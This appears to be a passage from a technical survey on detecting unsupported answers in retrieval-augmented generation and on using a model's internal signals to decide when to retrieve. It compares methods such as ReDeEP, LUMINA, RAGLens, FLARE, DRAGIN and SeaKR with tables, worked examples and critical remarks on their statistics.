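Yeh and colleagues checked their scores against four predictions. They expected passage use to be higher with retrieved passages than without, and higher when summarizing than when answering questions. They expected memory use to be higher without passages, and higher when turning data into prose than when summarizing. All four predictions held in Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with p-values below 0.001.

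These are useful checks that earlier work lacked, but they were fairly easy to pass. Each test used more than 65,000 tokens, so even tiny differences were statistically significant. The smallest t-statistic, 6.2, corresponds to a difference of about a twentieth of a standard deviation if the two groups were equally large. A measure of the model's uncertainty could also satisfy the predictions about memory, since a model without passages has less information to work with.

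On RAGTruth, LUMINA's AUC was 0.04 to 0.05 higher than ReDeEP's for the two Llama 2 models and about the same for the other two. The gap was much larger on HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, where LUMINA scored 0.915 to 0.990 and ReDeEP scored 0.677 to 0.787. But the published precision and recall figures imply that HalluRAG's test set had only 79 answers per model, of which 20, 12 and 10 were unsupported for the three models tested. For Llama 2 7B, a simple measure of the generator's uncertainty did almost as well as LUMINA on HalluRAG, with an AUC of 0.910.

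### Uncertainty about meaning

*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) keeps ReDeEP's structure but changes what the two scores compare. Wang objects that token probabilities vary with wording, so two answers with the same meaning can get very different scores. Semantic entropy addresses this by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and computing the entropy of the groups. If eight of ten samples name Warsaw and two name London, the entropy is 0.72 bits, however the answers are worded.

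Sampling for every token would be far too slow, so Wang trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from a hidden state. His parametric score is the change in predicted entropy across a feed-forward layer. His external score compares the current token's entropy with the mean μ and standard deviation σ for the passage tokens it attends to:

$$E_n=\frac{\text{entropy}_n-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Because ReDeEP's formula subtracts the external score, a token oddly counts as better supported when the model's uncertainty about it is greater than the passage's.

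The improvements over ReDeEP are small. Across three models and two datasets, the AUC changed by between −0.001 and +0.025. Wang's introduction reports accuracy gains over ReDeEP of 3% to 10%, but the largest such gain in his results table is 2.8 percentage points, and accuracy fell in one of the six comparisons. The method still needs different settings for each model and dataset, ranging from 1 to 10 heads and from 2 to 15 layers.

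### Features for unsupported details

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGLens, which passes one layer's hidden states for the answer's tokens through a sparse autoencoder. It then learns from labelled examples which features are associated with unsupported answers. This requires no assumption about which components handle passages and which handle memory.

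For each feature k, the method keeps only its highest activation anywhere in the answer. It then selects the features that carry the most information about the label and adds up their effects:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\sum_{k}g_k\Big(\max_t f_{t,k}\Big)$$

Here p is the probability that the answer is unsupported, and each g_k is a curve fitted to the training data. Because the effects add up, a user can see how much each feature contributed to a decision.

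Taking the maximum matters for long answers. If a feature reaches 5 on one invented date in a 100-token summary and is otherwise inactive, its average is 0.05, while its maximum is still 5. LUMINA, which averages over tokens, has trouble with such cases. GPT-5 classified 50 unsupported answers that LUMINA had missed and attributed 64% of the misses to summaries being mostly faithful to their sources.

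In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the most predictive features was active on numbers and times that the passages didn't support, such as "at the age of 34" when the passages gave no age. Another was active on words taken from the passages and lowered the estimated risk. Xiong and colleagues report that altering the passages changes the features' activations, which suggests the features depend on more than the answer.

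Llama 2 7B was then given the detector's findings and asked to revise its answers. Human annotators judged 71% of a sample of 45 original answers to be unsupported, compared with 62% of the answers revised after a general warning and 56% of those revised after feedback on specific words. The experiment did not test simply asking the model to check its work, so part of the improvement may come from having a second attempt.

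Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, go further and label every token. Their method runs a fixed answer with and without the passages and takes the difference between the two final-layer hidden states:

$$\Delta\mathbf{h}_i=\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{with}}-\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{without}},\qquad \mathbf{c}_i=\Delta\mathbf{h}_i-\sum_{j<i}a_{ij}\,\Delta\mathbf{h}_j$$

The vector **c** accounts for information already in the answer. Once Ubisoft appears in the answer, the passage may have little direct effect on a later mention of the company, because the model can get the name from its own earlier text. The sum estimates this indirect influence using the attention a_ij from token i to earlier answer tokens, and **c** is what remains after subtracting that estimate. A classifier trained on labelled tokens takes both vectors as input, and a final step smooths its scores because annotators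 usually mark whole phrases.

Furumai and colleagues report better token-level detection than five other methods, including RAGLens, with three models on HalluRAG and the question-answering part of RAGTruth. Some of those methods were designed to judge whole answers, so they had to be adapted. The approach assumes that the passages influence supported tokens more than unsupported ones, which may not hold when the model misreads a passage. The classifier might still catch such an error, because it receives the direction of the change as well as its size.

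### Comparing the detectors

Comparisons between papers are fair only when the dataset, model and metric match, and even then the results can differ. The table gives AUCs for RAGTruth answers written by Llama 2 7B and 13B. RAGAS and RefChecker work only from the text, using language models to split an answer into claims and check each claim against the passages. SAPLMA trains a classifier on ordinary hidden states.

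| Method | 7B, from Xiong and colleagues | 7B, from Yeh and colleagues | 13B, from Xiong and colleagues | 13B, from Yeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 0.729 | – | 0.754 | – |
| RefChecker | 0.691 | 0.587 | 0.790 | 0.636 |
| SAPLMA | 0.711 | 0.651 | 0.803 | 0.834 |
| ReDeEP | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.824 | 0.806 |
| LUMINA | – | 0.765 | – | 0.857 |
| RAGLens | 0.841 | – | 0.896 | – |

RefChecker's scores differ by 0.10 and 0.15 between the two papers, which is more than most of the gaps between methods. With 450 test answers per model, each AUC also has a standard error of about 0.02. RAGLens's lead for the 7B model is large enough to take seriously. However, RAGLens learns from thousands of labelled answers and LUMINA needs none, so they suit different situations.

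ReDeEP's lead over RAGAS for the 7B model is only 0.017, and RAGAS was using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A stronger model that reads only the text might well have beaten ReDeEP. Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) make such a comparison in *InterpDetect*, using questions about companies' financial reports. They computed ReDeEP's chunk scores for every head and layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and trained a classifier on them. The table shows precision (the share of flagged answers that were unsupported), recall (the share of unsupported answers that were flagged) and F1, all as percentages.

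| Detector | Answers by Qwen3-0.6B: precision / recall / F1 | Answers by GPT-4.1 mini: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text only | 77.3 / 93.0 / 84.4 | 91.7 / 66.3 / 76.9 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4.1, text only | 68.5 / 89.8 / 77.7 | 75.3 / 77.1 / 76.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, text only | 70.3 / 20.3 / 31.5 | 78.8 / 31.3 / 44.8 |
| InterpDetect | 63.9 / 89.8 / 74.7 | 62.9 / 94.0 / 75.4 |

InterpDetect did far better than asking the small model to judge the answers, and its F1 on GPT-4.1 mini's answers was close to GPT-5's. But the two detectors made different errors. More than a third of the answers that InterpDetect flagged were supported, compared with 8% of those that GPT-5 flagged.

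The labels also favour some detectors. Tan and colleagues trained InterpDetect's classifier on labels from LettuceDetect, a text-only detector, keeping an answer if at least one of two language models agreed with its label. The classifier therefore learned partly to imitate LettuceDetect. Labels vary a lot with the judge, too. GPT-4o labelled 38% of the 450 original answers in Xiong and colleagues' revision experiment as unsupported, while OpenAI's o3 labelled 64% of the same answers that way.

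### New models and new domains

A detector can get its signals by running the passages and the finished answer through any open-weight model, even if a different model wrote the answer. It can therefore check answers from models whose hidden states are not public, such as GPT-4.1 mini. Tan and colleagues' classifier, trained on Qwen's answers, transferred to GPT-4.1 mini's answers with no loss of F1. LUMINA also worked when one model supplied the signals for another's answers, including newer models such as Qwen3-4B and Llama 4.

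Detection is harder on new subjects and tasks. Xiong and colleagues trained RAGLens on one dataset and tested it on others. Besides RAGTruth, they used AggreFact and TofuEval, which each cover a single task. The table gives the AUC when the features come from Llama 2 7B.

| Training data | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on AggreFact | Tested on TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
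| AggreFact | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| TofuEval | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

When trained on RAGTruth's three tasks, the detector did almost as well on TofuEval as when trained on TofuEval itself. When trained on AggreFact, it was close to chance on RAGTruth, and with Llama 2 13B it scored 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Performance also depended on the training task within RAGTruth. A detector trained on summaries scored 0.83 on answers to questions, but one trained on prose written from data scored only 0.54 on summaries.

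Poor passages are also a problem because ReDeEP and LUMINA assume that retrieval has succeeded. Yeh and colleagues removed up to 30% of the sentences from the passages and found little change for three of four models. In their error analysis, however, GPT-5 attributed 24% of false alarms to irrelevant or vague passages. In such cases a generator may correctly say that it can't answer, but this response shows little influence from the passages.

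### Does successful detection confirm the mechanism?

ReDeEP's scores detect unsupported answers, as they should if its hypothesis is correct. But they would also do so if supported answers merely resembled their passages more closely and were easier to predict.

The transfer between models favours this simpler explanation. Qwen3-0.6B's feed-forward layers can't have caused an error in an answer that GPT-4.1 mini wrote. When Qwen's signals detect the error, they reflect how the finished answer relates to the passages as Qwen processes them. The two models may still handle passages in similar ways, so that text that is hard for one to derive from the passages is also hard for the other, but the detection results don't test this.

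Studies also differ on which components they link to unsupported answers. In Qwen3-0.6B, Tan and colleagues did not reproduce the correlation with copying heads that Sun and colleagues reported, but later feed-forward layers again changed the prediction more in unsupported answers. For summaries and answers to questions, RAGLens worked best with features from the middle layers. This doesn't contradict ReDeEP, since those features could detect a problem that arises later or elsewhere, but it doesn't support a special role for the later layers either.

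A more direct test would compare the generator's own signals with those of a different model of similar size and ability. If the signals capture the process that produced the error, the generator's own should work better. In Yeh and colleagues' experiments, signals from Llama 2 7B detected Llama 3 8B's unsupported answers at least as well as Llama 3 8B's own signals did.

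## Using internal signals to decide when to retrieve

Detectors of unsupported answers check text that the generator has already written. In adaptive retrieval, a system uses similar signals while the generator is still writing to decide whether to search. The generator's state determines whether a search happens and often what the retriever searches for. The aim is to search only for information the generator lacks, which saves computation and avoids passages that could mislead it.

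### One round of the loop

Yao, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SeaKR*, give an example in which a model has to say which of two film directors, Alejandro Jodorowsky or Philip Saville, lived longer. An earlier search had already supplied Saville's dates, 1930 to 2016. The next round went as follows:

1. The model drafted a sentence without any new passage: "Alejandro Jodorowsky was born on 7 July 1929."
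2. The system estimated the model's uncertainty. The score was −4.4, above the threshold of −6, so the system started a search.
3. It made a query from the draft by deleting words with a low probability, which keeps a doubtful date from misleading the retriever.
4. The retriever returned three passages, and the system kept one that gave the birth date as 17 February 1929.
5. The model wrote the sentence again with this passage in its prompt, then continued with the answer.

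If the score had been below −6, the model would have continued without a search. Adaptive methods differ most in how they estimate uncertainty.

### Token probabilities and attention

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, proposed one of the simplest rules. Their method, FLARE, searches if any token w_i in the drafted sentence has a probability below a threshold θ:

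$$\min_i\,p(w_i)<\theta$$

With θ = 0 it never searches during the answer, and with θ = 1 it searches for practically every sentence.

A token can also have a low probability because several wordings would fit equally well. DRAGIN, from Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, therefore considers how much each token matters. It multiplies the entropy H_i of the model's prediction at token i by the highest attention weight that any later token j gives to token i. The factor s_i is 0 for common function words and 1 for all others:

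$$S_i=H_i\cdot\max_{j>i}A_{ji}\cdot s_i$$

DRAGIN searches if any token's score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the model produced these values for part of the draft about Jodorowsky, with entropy in bits:

| Token | Probability | Entropy | Highest later attention | DRAGIN score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0 (function word) |
| born | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
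| July | 0.35 | 2.4 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 1929 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

With θ = 0.4, FLARE searches because "7" and "July" fall below the threshold. It can mask both words and use the rest of the sentence as the query. With a threshold of 0.6, DRAGIN searches because of "7" alone. It builds the query from the earlier words that received the most attention at that position, perhaps "Alejandro Jodorowsky born". It then cuts the draft just before "7", and the model continues from there. If FLARE's threshold were 0.7, the word "was" would be enough to trigger a search, although no fact depends on it.

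With text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, FLARE outperformed both no retrieval and a single search at the start. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model gave exactly the right answer to 28.2% of questions without retrieval, 39.4% with one search and 51.0% with FLARE. On StrategyQA, one search lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. When the researchers varied the threshold, accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA levelled off once the system was searching for about 60% of sentences, and accuracy on StrategyQA fell when the system searched for more than half.

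Part of FLARE's advantage comes from using its draft of the next sentence as the search query. When the system searched at every sentence, it answered 48.8% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions exactly with this query, compared with 39.0% when the query was the previous sentence.

Su and colleagues tested timing separately by giving every method the same kind of query. On IIRC, a set of questions that need information from several articles, Llama 2 13B answered 18.7% of questions exactly right with DRAGIN's timing, 12.8% with FLARE's and 17.1% with a search after every sentence. DRAGIN's rule evidently triggered searches at better moments than FLARE's. But the model got 19.6% right with a single search, which used the original question and ran before the model wrote anything. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the full DRAGIN method beat a single search by 30.4% to 24.5%, so the benefit of searching mid-answer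 depends on the questions.

### Hidden states

Token probabilities also vary with wording, so SeaKR compares hidden states instead. It samples 20 continuations of the same prompt and takes the hidden state **h** at the end of each one, from the middle layer. The Gram matrix G contains the inner product of every pair of these vectors, and its determinant measures how widely they spread:

$$G_{ij}=\mathbf{h}_i^\top\mathbf{h}_j,\qquad U=\log\det(G+\alpha I)$$

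The small constant α keeps the determinant above zero. The paper describes the score as a determinant, but the published values are negative, so they are presumably logarithms. SeaKR searches if U exceeds a threshold.

Samples that disagree give a higher score. Suppose there are two samples, their vectors have length 1, and α is 0.1. The determinant is then 1.1² minus the square of the vectors' cosine similarity. If the similarity is 0.99, the determinant is 0.23 and U is −1.47. If it is 0.2, the determinant is 1.17 and U is 0.16.

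SeaKR uses the same score to choose among passages, keeping the one that leaves the model least uncertain. In the Jodorowsky example, the retriever's top passage, about a film he couldn't finance, scored −4.37. The second passage, which contained his birth date, scored −4.91, so SeaKR correctly kept it. But the same rule could just as easily select a passage that makes the model confident in a false date.

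The choice of passage seems to matter more than the decision to search. Yao and colleagues removed each part of their method in turn, using Llama 2 7B and 500 questions per dataset. Searching at every step instead of selectively lowered F1 by only 0.3 to 2.1 points, while always keeping the retriever's top passage lowered it by 1.1 to 2.8 points. Replacing the hidden-state score with an ordinary entropy measure lowered it by 0.6 to 1.8 points, so reading the model's internal states gave only a small improvement.

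Baek, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Probing-RAG*, trained probes to make the decision. The model first writes its reasoning and an answer. The system averages the hidden states over these tokens at several layers and passes each average to a small neural network, which produces one score for searching and one for stopping. It adds up the differences and searches if

$$\sum_{\ell}\big(z_\ell^{\text{search}}-z_\ell^{\text{stop}}\big)>\theta$$

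If two layers give differences of 1.2 and −0.4 and θ is 0, the sum is 0.8 and the system searches. It then repeats the test on each new answer, up to a maximum number of rounds.

The training set contained about 26,000 answers, half right and half wrong, some written with passages and some without. Most of the probes distinguished right from wrong answers about 70% of the time. With Gemma 2B as the generator, Probing-RAG skipped retrieval for 57.5% of 2,500 questions and averaged 0.8 searches per question, compared with 5.4 for DRAGIN. Its accuracy averaged 35.8% over five datasets, compared with 29.2% with no search and 27.4% with one search per question.

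Some of this improvement must come from features of Probing-RAG other than better decisions about when to search, such as repeated searches and queries that include the model's draft reasoning. On HotpotQA, Gemma 2B answered 28.0% of questions correctly without a search and 28.2% with one. Baek and colleagues report that 73.8% of the questions it got right without a search were also right with one. A perfect choice between the two conditions would therefore get about 35.5% of questions right, but Probing-RAG got 39.4%.

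### Comparison with plain uncertainty estimates

These methods change several things at once, so it is useful to compare them with simpler ones. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared eight adaptive retrieval methods with 27 standard uncertainty estimates. With the standard estimates, the model answers once without passages, and the system searches if the answer looks uncertain. All the tests used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 500 questions from each of six datasets.

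The table gives the percentage of responses containing the correct answer and the average number of generator calls and searches per question. Mean entropy, one of the simplest uncertainty estimates, is the average entropy of the answer's tokens.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6 / 1.0 / 0 | 63.6 / 1.0 / 0 | 28.6 / 1.0 / 0 |
| Always search once | 49.6 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 61.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 41.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
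| FLARE | 45.0 / 3.1 / 2.1 | 64.8 / 2.1 / 1.4 | 37.2 / 5.1 / 4.1 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 / 4.5 / 2.2 | 66.6 / 4.1 / 2.1 | 43.0 / 5.1 / 2.6 |
| SeaKR | 40.6 / 14.6 / 1.0 | – | 42.4 / 9.9 / 1.8 |
| Mean entropy | 49.8 / 1.9 / 0.9 | 65.0 / 1.3 / 0.3 | 41.0 / 2.0 / 1.0 |

Mean entropy does about as well as the elaborate methods on these datasets and uses much less computation. SeaKR's samples can run in parallel, so its delay doesn't grow in proportion to the number of calls. With 500 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so most of the differences between the better methods could be due to chance.

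Of the three datasets, mean entropy saves many searches only on TriviaQA. Always searching would have been better on HotpotQA, where mean entropy triggered a search for 99% of the questions. Accuracy was exactly the same, but using mean entropy took twice as many generator calls because the model first tried to answer without searching.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues are generous in concluding that uncertainty estimates match the elaborate methods on questions that need several facts. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the best estimate reached 38.4% and DRAGIN reached 45.6%. On MuSiQue, the best estimate reached 10.4%, while Adaptive-RAG, which uses a separate classifier to choose between no search, one search and several, reached 14.0%. The uncertainty methods search at most once, and a single search often can't find every fact these questions need.

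The study also measured how well each signal predicted whether the model could answer without a search. DRAGIN had some of the best accuracy scores, but its AUC was between 0.46 and 0.58, close to chance, so little of its accuracy can come from detecting when the model could answer unaided. Mean entropy had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.74. SeaKR's hidden-state score was best on TriviaQA, at 0.78, but fell to 0.37 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the model tended to be right *more* often when the score was high.

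The uncertainty methods had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers used labelled questions from each dataset to train a classifier that turned the estimates into retrieval decisions. When they applied these classifiers to other datasets, accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the systems tended to search more often.

### Features for known and unknown names

All of these signals appear only after the model has drafted some text. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found an earlier one, at the last token of a name in the question. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features active on one group but not the other.

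The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The researchers found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names of each of the four types. Without intervention, the model declined to answer some of them. Strengthening the unknown-name feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100% and could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent details about a player who doesn't exist. Random features served as a control. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

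The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state itself, so this experiment doesn't show that the features matter at their normal strength. A second test is more convincing on that point. If **d** is the unknown-name direction, scaled to length 1, the researchers changed every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

$$W'=W-W\mathbf{d}\mathbf{d}^\top$$

No component could then write in that direction, and refusals dropped sharply. This is causal evidence that the chat model uses the direction when it declines to answer.

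The features also affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, attention heads that extract facts attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even when the name was known, so it may make the model worse at recalling facts as well as more likely to decline to answer.

A RAG system could use the unknown-name feature to start a search before the model writes anything, so it wouldn't need to generate a draft first. But Ferrando and colleagues tested refusals, not searches. A model can also recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. In SeaKR's example, the model gave the right year of birth for Jodorowsky but the wrong day and month. If the feature had marked his name as known, the system would not have searched for the date.

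### Models that request their own searches

In the methods above, an external rule uses the signal to decide when to call the retriever. A model can also learn to request a search in its output. One version of FLARE gives the model examples of writing a search command whenever it needs information. This version matched the reference answer exactly on 42.4% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, compared with 51.0% for the version that uses token probabilities.

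Self-RAG (2023) instead fine-tunes the model to produce a special token when it needs retrieval. Yao and colleagues tested it against other methods using 7-billion-parameter models. On Natural Questions, which resembles Self-RAG's training data, it had an F1 of 40.2, compared with 35.5 for SeaKR. On HotpotQA, its F1 was 17.5, below the 27.5 of a Llama 2 model that reasoned step by step without retrieval. The learned decision about when to retrieve may transfer poorly to harder questions, but fine-tuning could also have weakened the model's reasoning, and these scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

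Other systems, including WebGPT, learn to operate a browser from examples or through reinforcement learning, and can make several queries before answering. Their search counts and accuracy are behavioural evidence, which shows when a model searches but not whether it searches because it has detected a gap in its knowledge. The model might instead have learned that questions with a certain wording usually need a search. Ferrando and colleagues' method suggests a way to distinguish these two explanations. If strengthening the unknown-name feature made a trained model search more often, and removing it made the model search less, the decision would depend at least partly on whether the model recognises the name.

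### Why uncertainty isn't enough

A system that searches only when the model seems uncertain can err by searching when the model would have answered correctly without retrieval, or by not searching when the model is confident but wrong.

Needless searches cost more than time. When Baek and colleagues gave Gemma 2B passages for every question, 15% to 30% of the answers that had been right without a search became wrong, depending on the dataset. With Probing-RAG, the loss was 3% to 9%. (On MuSiQue, the model had only about 24 right answers to lose, so the figure for that dataset is rough.)

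Confident errors are harder to prevent. FLARE, DRAGIN and SeaKR would all fail to trigger a search if the model stated an outdated fact confidently every time. Changing the threshold to trigger more searches would catch some of these errors but also cause more needless searches. Probes have a better chance in principle, because they are trained on whether answers were right, not on how sure the model seems. But at 70% accuracy they still miss many errors.

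Even a perfect estimate of what the model knows would not settle whether to search. What matters is how much the search would change the model's chance of a right answer (Δ in the table below). Uncertainty estimates concern only the chance without a search. Suppose a model has the following chances of answering four questions correctly:

| Situation | No search | Search | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact, relevant passage | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
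| Known fact, distracting passage | 0.95 | 0.70 | −0.25 |
| Unknown fact, relevant passage | 0.20 | 0.90 | +0.70 |
| Unknown fact, no useful passage | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

A rule based on uncertainty would search for both unknown facts, although only one of the searches helps.

The same problem occurs on MuSiQue, where Llama 3.1 8B answered 10.6% of questions correctly without a search and 10.0% with one. The uncertainty methods correctly detected that the model couldn't answer most questions on its own, so they triggered a search almost every time. But the searches didn't improve accuracy, because the retriever didn't find the necessary facts or the model couldn't combine them.

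In the Jodorowsky example, the model's uncertainty about his birthday was justified, but correcting the date could not change the answer. Both dates make him 89 at the end of 2018, when Yao and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia dates from, and Saville died at 86. The passage may still have helped, because it describes Jodorowsky as living.

A probe could learn to predict Δ directly. Baek and colleagues already had the model answer each training question with and without passages, but they labelled each answer separately as right or wrong. Labelling each question by whether retrieval turned a wrong answer into a right one would train the probe to predict when retrieval helps. The probe would apply only to the retriever and collection used in training, since a better retriever could make a useless search useful without any change in the generator.
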